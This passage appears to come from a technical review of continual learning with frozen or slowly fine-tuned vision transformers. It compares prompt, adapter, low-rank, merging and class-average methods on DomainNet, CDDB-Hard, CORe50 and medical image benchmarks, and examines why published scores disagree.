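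A misplaced artificial feature makes the two heads agree in the wrong place, leaving too little protection where the features of the old images lie. Its label is not wrong, because the old head supplies the target. Errors can also accumulate, since the "old" head at the third stage has already changed during the second.

Ignoring correlations causes a similar problem. If two features of a class always rise and fall together, drawing them independently loses that correlation. The penalty then penalizes some changes to the head that would not affect its outputs on real images, much as elastic weight consolidation does in the two-weight example.

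Lanzillotta and colleagues give some evidence that such details matter. They built a classifier from the means and covariance of a network's features, and its accuracy dropped sharply when they replaced the covariance with the identity matrix. Residual SODAP's simplification is less crude because it keeps the separate variances. Liu, Wu and colleagues had already named the Gaussian assumption as a main limitation of earlier feature replay.

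The stored statistics can also go out of date. They describe the features that the network produced with its earlier prompts, and new prompts change the features it produces for the same image.

### Results on medical images

Residual SODAP also changes how the model uses prompts. It adds a weighted sum of the prompts to the class token in each block, giving irrelevant prompts a weight of exactly zero. It freezes earlier prompts and adds the contribution of new ones at a tenth of full strength. The pool grows when a new domain changes which prompts the model selects. On the retinal images, it grew from 60 prompts to 84 and then to 94.

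Oh, Bae and Shin tested the method on three benchmarks. The first has three collections of retinal photographs with three classes: no diabetic retinopathy, non-proliferative retinopathy and the more advanced proliferative form. The second is the sequence of skin lesions, and the third is CORe50, which has eleven sessions and only ten object categories. Each table cell shows average incremental accuracy, then forgetting.

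| Method | Retinopathy (%, points) | Skin cancer (%, points) | CORe50 (%, points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DualPrompt | 46.7 / 29.1 | 63.7 / 1.2 | 97.5 / 3.6 |
| CODA-Prompt | 68.8 / 14.0 | 71.3 / 4.1 | 97.4 / 5.6 |
| OS-Prompt | 66.6 / 13.2 | 68.2 / 13.5 | 98.2 / 1.2 |
| OS-Prompt++ | 76.9 / 11.3 | 72.5 / 6.3 | 98.3 / 1.4 |
| Elastic weight consolidation (online version) | 71.5 / 17.4 | 70.8 / 15.7 | 98.9 / 2.9 |
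| Residual SODAP | 85.0 / 4.7 | 76.0 / 3.1 | 99.5 / 0.3 |

Residual SODAP has the highest accuracy on all three benchmarks. CORe50 is of little use for comparing the methods, because they all score above 97%. On skin cancer, DualPrompt forgets least but is also the least accurate method in the table. High accuracy on retinopathy can hide a medically important failure. Proliferative disease makes up only 5% to 8% of the images in each collection, so a model could miss every case of it and still exceed 90% accuracy.

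The ablation on retinal images gives only partial support to the idea that protecting the head is what helps.

| Version | Average incremental accuracy (%) | Forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 85.0 | 4.7 |
| No artificial features | 83.5 | 2.8 |
| No matching to the old head at all | 82.8 | 3.2 |

Matching the old head raises accuracy by 2.2 points but also increases forgetting. Without any protection for the head, the method still beats OS-Prompt++ by 5.9 points, so most of its lead comes from other parts. Removing the component that refines the prompt query lowers accuracy by 4.2 points, more than removing all the matching does.

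With the head unprotected, forgetting was only 3.2 points, so the head is unlikely to be the main cause, at least on these images. The pairing test used a different method and different images, and the head may matter more there. Oh, Bae and Shin also ran that test on Residual SODAP, again with skin lesions, and found that changing the head did noticeably less damage than in the baseline.

### The losses on DomainNet

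CODA-Prompt and the other shared-pool methods lost far more accuracy on DomainNet than any prompt method lost on skin lesions. The published accuracies are for whole models, so they do not separate the head's share of the loss from the prompts'. The head is a plausible cause because it has 345 classes on DomainNet instead of two, and it holds most of the trained parameters in a simple prompt method. The joint linear probe also beat every shared-pool method without any prompts, so the frozen features contain enough information for a single shared head to do much better. The shared-pool methods lack a way to reach that result by training on one domain at a time.

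But the head may not be the only cause of forgetting. Zhou and colleagues argue that training on new domains also overwrites prompts, and that the head then no longer fits the changed features. In their experiment on DomainNet, plain fine-tuning caused heavy forgetting even though each domain had its own class weights. That experiment trained the whole backbone, however, which prompt methods freeze.

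The pattern of losses is also hard to explain by changes in the head alone. Ramasesh and colleagues analysed a network with fixed features and a trainable last layer. Forgetting in such a network depends on the overlap between old and new features, so it should be worst for domains of intermediate similarity. Yet CODA-Prompt lost most on doodles, the domain least like the others. Either the frozen network gives doodles and photographs features that overlap more than their appearance suggests, or changes in the prompts caused much of the forgetting.

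The pairing test could settle this with little extra work. It would run the doodles through the final prompts with the head saved after the doodle stage, then through the earlier prompts with the final head. The results would show how much of CODA-Prompt's lost accuracy can be recovered by restoring only the head or only the prompts.

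## How much a prompt can learn, and how much pre-training already supplies

Preventing all forgetting would only preserve the accuracy a model first reached on each domain. The case for prompts assumes (premise 3) that frozen features and a few prompts are enough to make that accuracy high. Own-domain accuracy tests this assumption directly because it excludes forgetting and routing errors.

### Where prompts fall short

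Oh and colleagues measured own-domain accuracy for four sets of experts. Two sets have only prompts and a head. One is the image-only version of S-Prompts, with eight prompt vectors at the input, and the other is a version of Lamarck that adds one vector in each of the first five blocks. Full Lamarck and SOYO also train adapters inside the frozen network.

| Own-domain accuracy (%) | S-Prompts | Lamarck, prompts only | Lamarck | SOYO |
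|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipart | 77.9 | 77.9 | 80.3 | 80.9 |
| Infographics | 43.5 | 43.5 | 46.1 | 46.8 |
| Paintings | 74.2 | 74.5 | 75.6 | 76.1 |
| Doodles | 63.9 | 64.1 | 69.8 | 72.3 |
| Photographs | 86.9 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 87.4 |
| Sketches | 69.2 | 71.0 | 72.6 | 73.5 |
| Office-Home, average | 88.8 | 88.9 | 89.3 | 87.5 |
| CDDB-Hard, average | 87.0 | 89.3 | 94.8 | 88.2 |

On photographs, all four sets score within about half a point of each other. On doodles, Lamarck's prompt-only experts trail SOYO by 8.2 points, and adding adapters to them recovers 5.7 of those points. The backbone was pre-trained on ImageNet, which consists mostly of photographs, so a prompt seems to work best where the frozen features already suit the images. All four sets score below 47% on infographics, so most of the error there has little to do with the choice between prompts and adapters.

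The shortfall on doodles is partly due to these particular prompts. CODA-Prompt, which puts eight vectors in each of the first five blocks, reached 68.4% on doodles right after learning them, 1.4 points below Lamarck with adapters. Its average over the six domains at that stage was 71.3%, compared with 69.7% for Lamarck's prompt-only experts and 71.9% for full Lamarck.

Adapters do not always outperform prompts, either. SOYO has adapters in all twelve blocks but scores lower on average than the prompt-only version of Lamarck on Office-Home and CDDB-Hard. The gap on CDDB-Hard comes from one source of fakes, WhichFaceIsReal, where SOYO scored 72.0% and the prompt-only experts scored 91.1%. SOYO was ahead on the other four sources. WhichFaceIsReal has only about 2,000 images, but Lamarck's adapters averaged 94.2% on CDDB-Hard even when every expert started from scratch, so SOYO's weakness on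 WhichFaceIsReal probably comes from its own design or training settings.

### What an adapter changes

Lamarck puts an adapter after each of blocks 6 to 12. It replaces every image token $u$ with

$$u + U\,\text{GELU}\big(D\,\text{LN}(u)\big)$$

Here LN rescales the token's 768 numbers to a mean of zero and a variance of one. The matrix $D$ compresses them to 32 numbers, GELU keeps large positive values and suppresses negative ones, and the matrix $U$ expands the result back to 768. The adapter then adds this output to the original token. The first expert's $U$ starts at zero, so the network initially behaves as if it had no adapters.

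Suppose one row of $D$ responds to a wobbly closed curve, and the matching column of $U$ points in the direction the network uses for wheels. The representation of a patch showing a doodled wheel would then move toward that direction before reaching the next block, while that of a blank patch would barely change. A prefix cannot correct one patch and leave another alone as directly, because it offers every token the same few values and cannot reorder attention among the image tokens within its block.

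The seven adapters have 344,064 parameters in total, about 0.4% of the backbone. Oh and colleagues also replaced the adapters with 64 prompt tokens in each of the same blocks, which gives the same number of parameters. All scores below are from runs with the Mahalanobis router.

| Version of Lamarck | Office-Home (%) | CDDB-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts in blocks 1–5 only | 88.1 | 88.6 |
| + 64 prompt tokens in each of blocks 6–12 | 88.2 | 91.7 |
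| + adapters on the class token only | 88.2 | 92.3 |
| + adapters on every image token (full method) | 88.5 | 92.9 |
| Full method without its prompts | 88.6 | 92.7 |

On CDDB-Hard, adapters add 4.4 points and deep prompts add 3.2. Most of the adapters' gain therefore comes from training something in the later blocks, which none of the nine prompt methods in the comparison does. The form of the adapter accounts for the other 1.2 points. The deep-prompt control does not cover DomainNet, so it's unclear how much of the adapters' gain on that dataset's doodles deep prompts could match.

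This supports a weaker version of premise 3. Prompts can learn to detect fakes fairly well, but 448 extra vectors per expert is more than "a few prompts". Once the network has adapters, removing the prompts changes accuracy by less than a quarter of a point on either benchmark.

### Training the whole backbone slowly

If small changes inside the network help, it may not need to be frozen at all. In *SLCA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue that ordinary fine-tuning did badly in earlier comparisons largely because the learning rate was too high for the backbone. Large steps fit the features closely to each new task and gradually destroy their generality.

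Their method, also called SLCA, has three steps:

1. It trains the whole backbone with a learning rate of 0.0001 and the head with a rate of 0.01. The earlier comparisons had used 0.005 for both.
2. After each task, it stores the mean and covariance of each class's features.
3. Before testing, it draws 256 artificial features per class from Gaussian distributions with these means and covariances, and retrains the head on all of them together.

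The third step, called classifier alignment, addresses forgetting in the head. If $l$ is the vector of class scores for an artificial feature of class $y$, the loss is

$$-\log\frac{\exp\big(l_y/(\tau\|l\|)\big)}{\sum_c \exp\big(l_c/(\tau\|l\|)\big)}, \qquad \tau = 0.1$$

Dividing by the length of $l$ prevents training from lowering the loss just by making all the scores larger, which would leave the head overconfident.

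Zhang and colleagues tested SLCA on new classes, added in ten groups per dataset. Besides CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-R, they used a dataset of 200 bird species and another of 196 car models.

| Final accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-R | Birds | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One learning rate for everything | 41.8 | 27.0 | 40.0 | 27.6 |
| Slow backbone | 88.9 | 71.8 | 68.1 | 49.7 |
| Slow backbone, aligned head | 91.5 | 77.0 | 84.7 | 67.7 |
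| Frozen backbone, aligned head | 75.6 | 51.8 | 83.7 | 53.4 |
| Joint training | 93.2 | 79.6 | 88.0 | 80.3 |

Changing the learning rates alone added 47 points on CIFAR-100. In the formula for a single training step, the damage to an old score and the progress on new images are both proportional to the learning rate. Training the backbone slowly works because the pre-trained features need only small changes, while a new head has to learn its weights from scratch. When Zhang and colleagues trained a fresh linear head for all the classes on the final features, it almost matched joint training, so the slowly trained backbone had kept nearly all the information needed to classify the images.

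The fourth row shows that the full method's advantage over frozen features with an aligned head depends on the data. The frozen features come within a point of the full method on birds but are 25 points behind on ImageNet-R, which mixes artistic styles. ImageNet includes many bird species, which may be why the features needed so little adjustment for birds.

SLCA's main drawback is how much it has to store. Storing a separate covariance matrix for every class in every domain of DomainNet would take 1.2 billion numbers, 14 times the size of the backbone. Zhang and colleagues found that storing only the variances lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.8 on ImageNet-R.

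### Low-rank updates

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, changes a weight matrix without training all of its entries. It replaces a frozen matrix $W$ with

$$W + BA$$

where $B$ has only a few columns and $A$ the same small number of rows. For a matrix of 768 by 768 and a rank of 8, training adjusts 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824. An update to the query matrix changes how image tokens compare with one another, which a prefix in the same block cannot do.

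Low-rank updates can still interfere with old tasks. *Scalable Strategies for Continual Learning with Replay* (2025) merges each task's update into the model before training on the next task. It describes low-rank training as a compromise because it tends to learn less than full fine-tuning and therefore to forget less, and warns that the model may underfit a task that needs changes outside the few available directions. For object detection in changing domains, *Orthogonal Knowledge Refreshing for Domain-Incremental Object Detection* (2026) trains a separate update for each domain, because a shared one causes interference, and then adds them all to one model. Freezing the old updates is not enough to prevent interference, because adding a new one changes the features computed for images from every domain.

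The best evidence that low-rank updates can do better than prompts comes from *SLCA++* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which combines slow training with low-rank updates to the large matrices and direct training of the small parameters, such as biases. The version in the table doesn't use classifier alignment, so its lead does not come from that step.

| Method | Trained numbers (millions) | CIFAR-100 (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | Birds (%) | Cars (%) |
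|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2P | 0.46 | 82.8 | 66.5 | 62.2 | 38.2 |
| DualPrompt | 0.49 | 85.6 | 68.5 | 66.0 | 40.1 |
| CODA-Prompt | 3.84 | 86.6 | 75.3 | 72.6 | 44.9 |
| Slow low-rank training | 0.64 | 89.9 | 76.4 | 79.8 | 63.7 |

The low-rank method beats CODA-Prompt on all four datasets with a sixth of the parameters, even though CODA-Prompt's backbone had extra training on ImageNet labels. Its lead is about one point on ImageNet-R but 19 points on cars, the dataset Zhang and colleagues consider furthest from the pre-training images.

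Their one test with changing domains is less convincing. On DomainNet, the low-rank version with an aligned head scored 59.5% and the full version 61.2%, compared with 50.6% for image-only S-Prompts. But the S-Prompts score matches the one published in 2022, and S-Prompts reached 65.8% when Oh and colleagues retrained it.

Oh and colleagues also ran CONEC-LoRA, a 2026 method that applies rank-8 updates to the query and value matrices. All domains share the updates in blocks 1 to 6, and each has its own in blocks 7 to 12. A trained router selects the domain. CONEC-LoRA scored 68.2% on DomainNet, 2.3 points more than S-Prompts, and 87.8% on Office-Home, 0.8 points more. It averaged 69.5% on the DomainNet domains when tested right after learning each one, so it forgot little despite the shared updates.

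On CDDB-Hard, however, CONEC-LoRA scored 80.0%, 5.6 points less than S-Prompts. It would be about a point ahead without SAN, where it scored 46.7% on 33 test images. It also stored 23.2 million numbers for DomainNet, against 1.7 million for S-Prompts. These results suggest that low-rank updates usually learn more than prompts, but not by a wide margin when the domains change.

### Merging backbones and heads

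Fine-tuning a separate backbone for each domain would let each one learn freely, but storing and choosing among them would be expensive. DUCT, the method of Zhou and colleagues, combines them into one. Let $\theta_0$ be the pre-trained weights, $\theta_t$ the weights after fine-tuning them on domain $t$, and $M_t$ the merged backbone. Starting from $M_0 = \theta_0$, each domain adds part of its change:

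$$M_t = M_{t-1} + \alpha\, s_t\,(\theta_t - \theta_0), \qquad s_t = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\cos\big(\mu_c^{0},\, \mu_c^{t}\big)$$

The factor $\alpha$ is 0.5, $C$ is the number of classes, and $\mu_c^0$ and $\mu_c^t$ are the average features of class $c$ before and after fine-tuning. If these averages have a similarity of 0.8 after fine-tuning on doodles, the merged backbone takes on 40% of the change in the weights. It takes on a smaller share when a domain changes the features more.

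Merging changes the features of every image, so none of the existing heads fits them exactly. DUCT retrains the newest domain's head on that domain's images, but it no longer has images for the older ones. It therefore estimates how their heads should look:

1. For each domain, it records the average feature of every class in the original pre-trained network.
2. It finds the cheapest way to match the new domain's classes with the old ones, where the cost of a match is the squared distance between their averages. The result is a matrix $T$ of weights.
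3. It applies $T$ to the new head and averages the result with the old head: $W_{\text{old}} \leftarrow \tfrac12 W_{\text{old}} + \tfrac12 W_{\text{new}}T$.

For example, the weights for a doodled bicycle might move towards those for a photographed one, because those already fit the merged features. The labels show which classes correspond, but $T$ can also use a related class, such as motorbikes.

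In an ablation on CDDB-Hard, frozen features with class averages as the head scored 63.4%. Merging the backbones raised accuracy to 74.2%, and weighting them by similarity raised it to 76.8%. Retraining the new head then brought it to 80.3%, and adjusting the old heads brought it to 82.4%. The merged features therefore added about 13 points, and the changes to the heads added between 5 and 6.

### Frozen and fine-tuned methods compared

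These are the final accuracies from the common protocol of Oh and colleagues, with the joint linear probe for reference.

| Method | What it trains | DomainNet (%) | Office-Home (%) | CDDB-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint linear probe | Head | 64.1 | 87.0 | 80.6 |
| S-Prompts, image only | Prompts, heads | 65.8 | 87.0 | 85.6 |
| HiDe-Prompt | Prompts, heads | 64.5 | 88.1 | 86.4 |
| CONEC-LoRA | Low-rank updates, heads | 68.2 | 87.8 | 80.0 |
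| SOYO | Prompts, adapters, heads | 69.9 | 85.1 | 79.2 |
| Lamarck | Prompts, adapters, heads | 69.5 | 88.5 | 92.9 |
| SLCA | Whole network | 68.0 | 90.1 | 89.4 |
| DUCT | Whole network | 60.0 | 88.9 | 67.6 |

SLCA is more accurate than all nine prompt methods on all three benchmarks. The most useful comparison is with HiDe-Prompt, which also retrains its heads on artificial features. The main difference is that HiDe-Prompt freezes the backbone, while SLCA trains it at a low learning rate. SLCA leads by two to three and a half points on each benchmark, so freezing the backbone reduces accuracy somewhat, and a low learning rate protects old domains better than one would expect from the first premises of the argument.

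However, the frozen methods SOYO, Lamarck and CONEC-LoRA beat SLCA on DomainNet, and Lamarck also leads it by 3.6 points on CDDB-Hard. All three train separate parameters for each domain in the later blocks, so they can adjust the features for doodles without changing them for photographs.

DUCT beats every frozen method on Office-Home but trails far behind on the other two benchmarks, where it scores well below the 67.0% and 85.1% that Zhou and colleagues published. In their experiments, it beat all the prompt methods on all four benchmarks.

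### A linear head on frozen features

The linear probe measures how much of this accuracy the backbone supplies without prompts. S-Prompts exceeds it by 1.7 points on DomainNet, 5.0 on CDDB-Hard and less than 0.1 on Office-Home. No prompt method beats the probe by more than 1.7 points on Office-Home, so pre-training accounts for nearly all of the accuracy there.

The comparison is unfair in both directions. The probe trains on all the images at once, while the other methods learn the domains in sequence. But the probe has to fit every domain with a single head, and S-Prompts has a head for each. Giving each domain its own linear head on unprompted features would show more clearly what the prompts add, which could be even less than this comparison suggests.

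In *Supplementary Material for Dual Consolidation for Pre-Trained Model-Based Domain-Incremental Learning*, Zhou, Cai and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network jointly on all domains, which gives an estimate of how much better the features could be. The network reached 76.3% on DomainNet, 87.9% on Office-Home and 93.4% on CDDB-Hard, about 12, 1 and 13 points above the linear probe. These gaps are rough because the two experiments used different splits and versions of the backbone, and SLCA scored higher than this joint model on Office-Home. Still, they agree with the own-domain results that changing the features matters for doodles and fakes, but hardly at all for everyday objects in Office-Home.

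Frozen features are likely to fall short on CDDB-Hard because the backbone was pre-trained to recognise objects, which does not require preserving the faint traces that distinguish a generated face from a real one. The linear probe's accuracy ranges from 95% on GauGAN, whose fakes may leave more visible traces, to 71% on WildDeepfake, where full Lamarck reached 92%.

### Averages instead of training

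A head does not even need gradient descent. Nearest-class-mean classification averages the frozen features of each class's training images and gives a test image the label of the most similar average:

$$\hat y(x) = \arg\max_c\, \cos\big(\phi(x),\, \mu_c\big)$$

When domains change, the model can keep a separate average for each class in each domain, so doodled and photographed bicycles do not have to share one. Learning photographs adds new averages without changing the old ones. No trained parameter is overwritten, and the final classifier is the same whatever order the domains arrive in.

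SimpleCIL is this method with a pre-trained backbone. RanPAC, a stronger relative, first multiplies the features by a random matrix to give them more dimensions, and then uses their covariance as well as the class averages. It can update both without old images. Zhou and colleagues compared them with prompt methods over five domain orders:

| Method | DomainNet (%) | Office-Home (%) | CORe50 (%) | CDDB-Hard (%) |
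|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleCIL | 44.1 | 75.7 | 74.8 | 63.4 |
| RanPAC | 54.8 | 82.3 | 81.4 | 80.5 |
| L2P | 48.7 | 80.0 | 87.9 | 64.5 |
| DualPrompt | 50.5 | 80.9 | 87.3 | 71.4 |
| CODA-Prompt | 60.0 | 85.1 | 91.6 | 74.2 |
| S-Prompts, image only | 60.5 | 80.5 | 83.4 | 72.8 |

Plain averages come within about a point of L2P on CDDB-Hard and within five points on DomainNet, but they never win. RanPAC beats L2P and DualPrompt on three of the four benchmarks, and on CDDB-Hard it beats every prompt method by at least six points. The covariance probably helps as it does in the Mahalanobis router, by keeping the large differences between scenes from hiding the smaller ones between real and fake images.

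On CORe50, even L2P scores more than six points higher than RanPAC, and on DomainNet, CODA-Prompt and S-Prompts also beat it, so prompts do learn something useful on those benchmarks. But RanPAC trains neither the network nor any prompts, so a prompt method that loses to it has used the frozen network less effectively.

### When pre-training is weaker

Most of these backbones were pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, a collection of 14 million labelled images in nearly 22,000 classes. In *When Prompt-based Incremental Learning Does Not Meet Strong Pretraining*, Tang, Peng and Zheng (2023) asked what happens without such extensive pre-training. They pointed out that the frozen features also determine which prompts an image gets, so poor features can harm both prompt selection and classification.

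Researchers trained a small ViT on 50 classes of ImageNet, froze it, and then had each method learn 50 other classes in ten groups. Average incremental accuracy was 25.1% for L2P and 35.8% for DualPrompt. The two methods forgot only 1.7 and 4.5 points, respectively, because they mostly kept the first 50 classes and learned little about the rest. In a milder test, the researchers pre-trained on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, instead of ImageNet-21K. On CIFAR-100 split into twenty groups, this change lowered both prompt methods by about eight points and joint fine-tuning by three.

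Tang and colleagues proposed a small network that generates prompts from an image's intermediate features, and their method reached 75.5% accuracy in the test with 50 classes. Little of its lead came from the prompts. The method also trains the head on artificial features of old classes, which raised accuracy from 19.4% with the classification loss alone to 71.8%. Generating one prompt instead of none added only 4.1 points. Tang and colleagues showed that L2P and DualPrompt fail with a weak backbone, but the unprotected head may contribute as much to that failure as the features do.

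Self-supervised pre-training, which uses no labels, gives a similar picture. Zhang and colleagues repeated their tests on new classes with MoCo v3, a self-supervised ViT trained on the smaller ImageNet-1K:

| Final accuracy (%), MoCo v3 backbone | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-R | Birds | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen backbone, head only | 77.3 | 52.0 | 55.5 | 43.2 |
| Frozen backbone, aligned head | 82.0 | 56.5 | 73.0 | 63.0 |
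| L2P | 68.4 | 51.5 | 46.1 | 36.3 |
| DualPrompt | 74.3 | 59.3 | 48.5 | 37.0 |
| CODA-Prompt | 75.2 | 60.8 | 50.2 | 38.8 |
| SLCA++ (low-rank) | 84.8 | 69.0 | 75.5 | 69.7 |
| Joint training | 89.1 | 72.8 | 79.6 | 74.5 |

On three of the four datasets, training a head in sequence on the frozen features beat all three prompt methods. CODA-Prompt's accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 11 points lower than with the supervised backbone, while joint training lost only four. The lack of labels may have contributed to these drops, as may the much smaller pre-training set.

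That weakness has not carried over clearly to changing domains. The supplement by Zhou and colleagues compares several backbones, including one trained with DINO, an earlier self-supervised method. It does not name the benchmark, but the scores for the standard backbone match their DomainNet results with clipart first. Average incremental accuracy changed as follows:

| Method | Supervised ViT-Base (%) | DINO ViT-Base (%) | Smaller ViT (%) |
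|---|---|---|---|
| CODA-Prompt | 58.5 | 55.5 | 52.9 |
| S-Prompts, image only | 58.2 | 60.1 | 55.1 |
| EASE (adapters, class averages) | 53.0 | 38.7 | 40.8 |
| DUCT | 67.3 | 62.9 | 64.6 |

S-Prompts did slightly better with DINO, and DUCT's lead over S-Prompts shrank from nine points to three. EASE, which trains adapters and no prompts, lost the most. Methods without prompts can therefore also depend on a particular kind of pre-training, and a separate prompt for each domain can work with a self-supervised backbone.

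The 2026 experiments by Oh and colleagues support the same conclusion. With DINOv2, a stronger self-supervised backbone, Lamarck's prompt-only experts scored 88.6% on Office-Home and 91.2% on CDDB-Hard, 0.4 and 2.6 points more than with the supervised one. Adapters still added 0.8 and 2.9 points. However, using DINOv2 tests pre-training without labels, not weak pre-training. A closer counterpart to the 2023 experiment would remove the benchmark's classes from the pre-training data. Many objects in DomainNet and Office-Home also appear in ImageNet, so a prompt for doodled bicycles usually starts from a network that has already learned to recognise bicycles.

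## What the published scores can and cannot show

The pre-trained backbone is only one of the settings that vary between papers. Researchers also split the images differently, train for different lengths of time and set up the classification head in different ways. Their scores for the same method can be almost 20 points apart, as these final accuracies on DomainNet show:

| Method | S-Prompts paper (%) | DUCT paper (%) | Drift paper (%) | Lamarck paper (%) |
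|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2P | 40.2 | 48.7 | – | – |
| S-Prompts, image only | 50.6 | 60.5 | – | 65.8 |
| CODA-Prompt | – | 60.0 | 53.6 | 50.6 |
| DUCT | – | 67.0 | 66.4 | 60.0 |
| SOYO | – | – | 51.2 | 69.9 |

The first column comes from Wang and colleagues and the second from Zhou and colleagues. The drift paper, by Kong and colleagues, and the Lamarck paper, by Oh and colleagues, have the same three authors and both appeared in November 2026. Yet SOYO ranks eighth of nine methods in one and first of thirteen in the other.

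### Tracing the differences

| Setting on DomainNet | Drift paper | Lamarck paper |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | DINOv2, pre-trained without labels | ViT-B/16, pre-trained on ImageNet labels |
| Test images | About a tenth of each class in each domain | The official test set |
| Passes through each domain's images | 10 | 15 |
| Domain order | Clipart first, sketches last | The same |

The domain order is the same in both papers, so it cannot explain SOYO's 19-point gap. Conditions that affect every method alike can't either, because CODA-Prompt, OS-Prompt and OS-Prompt++ scored two to three points higher in the drift paper, while SOYO scored lower.

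The forgetting figures narrow the search. Final accuracy and forgetting together give the average of each domain's best accuracy:

$$\text{average peak accuracy} = \text{final accuracy} + \frac{T-1}{T}\times\text{forgetting}$$

For CODA-Prompt, the drift paper's figures give 53.6 + 5/6 × 21.5 = 71.5%, almost the same as the 71.3% that Oh and colleagues measured right after each domain. For SOYO, the drift paper's figures give 52.9%, compared with 71.0% in the Lamarck paper. SOYO forgot little in either paper, but it never learned the domains well in the drift paper.

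The scores may differ because the two papers ran different versions of SOYO. The original SOYO paper reported 53.3% when its selector chose among S-Prompts experts, which have no adapters. Oh and colleagues ran the released version, which has adapters after all twelve blocks. Unsuitable training settings could also have caused the low score, but the drift paper does not list the settings it used for the comparison methods.

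The gap for DUCT is harder to explain. Oh and colleagues used DUCT's released settings, which on DomainNet merge only a quarter of each domain's weight change into the backbone. Kong and colleagues may have used another ratio or another backbone. On CDDB-Hard, the two reruns scored 71.2% and 67.6%, far below the 85.1% that Zhou and colleagues published. The published score averages five domain orders, while both reruns used a single order, so domain order may have affected the CDDB-Hard results.

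By contrast, the accuracy of image-only S-Prompts on CDDB-Hard rose from 74.5% in its own paper to 85.6% in the rerun. Less forgetting can explain only about one of those 11 points, since the method lost just 1.3 points to forgetting in 2022. The rerun used eight prompt vectors instead of ten, which is unlikely to have helped, because Wang and colleagues found that very short prompts lowered accuracy. The backbone may have contributed, since the average incremental accuracy of S-Prompts rose by 2.2 points when Oh and colleagues replaced their backbone with DINOv2.

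The rerun also used different training and test images, because Oh and colleagues pooled the official training and validation images and split them again. Even the jointly trained version from 2022 scored only 85.5%, so the newer setup may be easier or better trained. No experiment changes these settings one at a time.

Sometimes the same name also refers to two different methods. *Addressing Imbalanced Domain-Incremental Learning through Dual-Balance Collaborative Experts* describes a version of L2P that adds a new set of class outputs for every domain. With 345 classes, outputs 12 and 357 both stand for class 12. The shared-pool methods in the Lamarck paper have one set of outputs, which is retrained on every domain. With separate outputs, training on a new domain doesn't change the old output weights, and this difference alone may make a method forget less in one paper than in another.

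### Accuracy and forgetting together

Here are all of Kong and colleagues' results, with final accuracy followed by forgetting in each cell. DIDD condenses training data into synthetic images, and MoE mixes several adapters.

| Method | DomainNet (%, points) | CORe50 (%, points) | Office-Home (%, points) | CDDB-Hard (%, points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIDD | 9.4 / 4.8 | 55.9 / 22.6 | 29.5 / 3.9 | 54.5 / 1.7 |
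| CODA-Prompt | 53.6 / 21.5 | 99.1 / 0.8 | 87.2 / 4.7 | 67.8 / 12.9 |
| OS-Prompt | 52.1 / 23.3 | 99.2 / 0.8 | 86.6 / 5.5 | 66.9 / 20.2 |
| OS-Prompt++ | 51.4 / 24.3 | 99.2 / 0.8 | 86.3 / 5.2 | 67.5 / 17.9 |
| MoE | 63.6 / 17.9 | 99.3 / 0.5 | 87.5 / 1.8 | 81.4 / 8.3 |
| GraphKeeper | 51.8 / 8.6 | 98.2 / 0.3 | 22.6 / 0.6 | 61.6 / 1.9 |
| SOYO | 51.2 / 2.0 | 99.6 / 0.1 | 72.3 / 0.3 | 78.3 / 2.4 |
| DUCT | 66.4 / 4.1 | 94.4 / 0.4 | 87.2 / 4.3 | 71.2 / 39.0 |
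| Their own method | 61.8 / 4.0 | 99.7 / 0.3 | 87.8 / 0.2 | 79.4 / 6.7 |

Like GraphKeeper on Office-Home, DIDD on CDDB-Hard combines low forgetting with low accuracy. It has the lowest forgetting on that benchmark, at 1.7 points, but its accuracy is only 4.5 points above guessing. On DomainNet, SOYO forgets least and CODA-Prompt forgets ten times as much, yet CODA-Prompt ends with higher accuracy.

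Under the paper's own definitions, DUCT's figures on CDDB-Hard imply an average peak accuracy of 71.2 + 4/5 × 39.0 = 102.4%. This is impossible, so at least one of the two figures must be wrong. Kong and colleagues use the 39 points as their main evidence that DUCT is unreliable, and that criticism therefore needs checking.

Their own method also had an advantage in tuning. They chose two of its settings separately for each benchmark by trying a grid of values with one random seed. On CDDB-Hard, the official validation images served as the test set, so they may have used test scores to choose the settings.

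Neither measure reflects speed or memory use. In the Lamarck paper, SOYO scored four points higher than S-Prompts on DomainNet but classified 44 images per second, against 155 for S-Prompts. Much of this slowdown is avoidable, because SOYO's released code runs the network once for every domain and then keeps only the selected expert's output. For training on DomainNet, MoE needed 32 gigabytes of graphics memory and Kong and colleagues' method needed 3.

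### Two questions asked of CORe50

The older CORe50 protocol tests a model only on filming sessions it never trained on. Accuracy often rises as training adds sessions. In a version with unequal class sizes, CODA-Prompt averaged 72.8% over all stages and finished at 81.4%.

Kong and colleagues instead test on the sessions the model learned. Seven of their nine methods score above 98%, so those seven are hard to tell apart.

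Kong and colleagues split the images in a way that makes the test even easier. Each session contains one video of about 300 frames for each object. They divide the images of every class within every session, so frames from the same video end up in both the training set and the test set. A test image may be nearly identical to a training image, with the same object, hand and background.

The 83.1% that S-Prompts scored in 2022 and the 99.1% that CODA-Prompt scored in 2026 measure different things. A test that held out whole videos from the learned sessions would measure forgetting better, but CORe50 has only one video of each object per session.

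### Thirty-three images

On CDDB-Hard, the ranking can depend on how the average treats SAN, the source of fakes with 33 test images in the Lamarck paper. These are the results with three different ways of averaging:

| Method | Every domain equal (%) | Every image equal (%) | Every domain equal, without SAN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOYO | 79.2 | 91.2 | 87.5 |
| CONEC-LoRA | 80.0 | 86.4 | 88.3 |
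| S-Prompts, image only | 85.6 | 86.4 | 87.2 |
| Hash | 87.8 | 88.8 | 90.0 |
| Lamarck | 92.9 | 96.0 | 96.9 |

SOYO scores six points lower than S-Prompts when every domain counts equally, but five points higher when every image does. SOYO classified only about 15 of the 33 SAN images correctly. Because the usual score weights domains equally, one SAN image changes it by 0.6 points, as much as 24 of GauGAN's 800 images.

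An average that counts every image equally could be high even if a method failed on both small sources, because GauGAN and WildDeepfake make up 76% of the test images. Reporting accuracy separately for each domain is more informative than either average.

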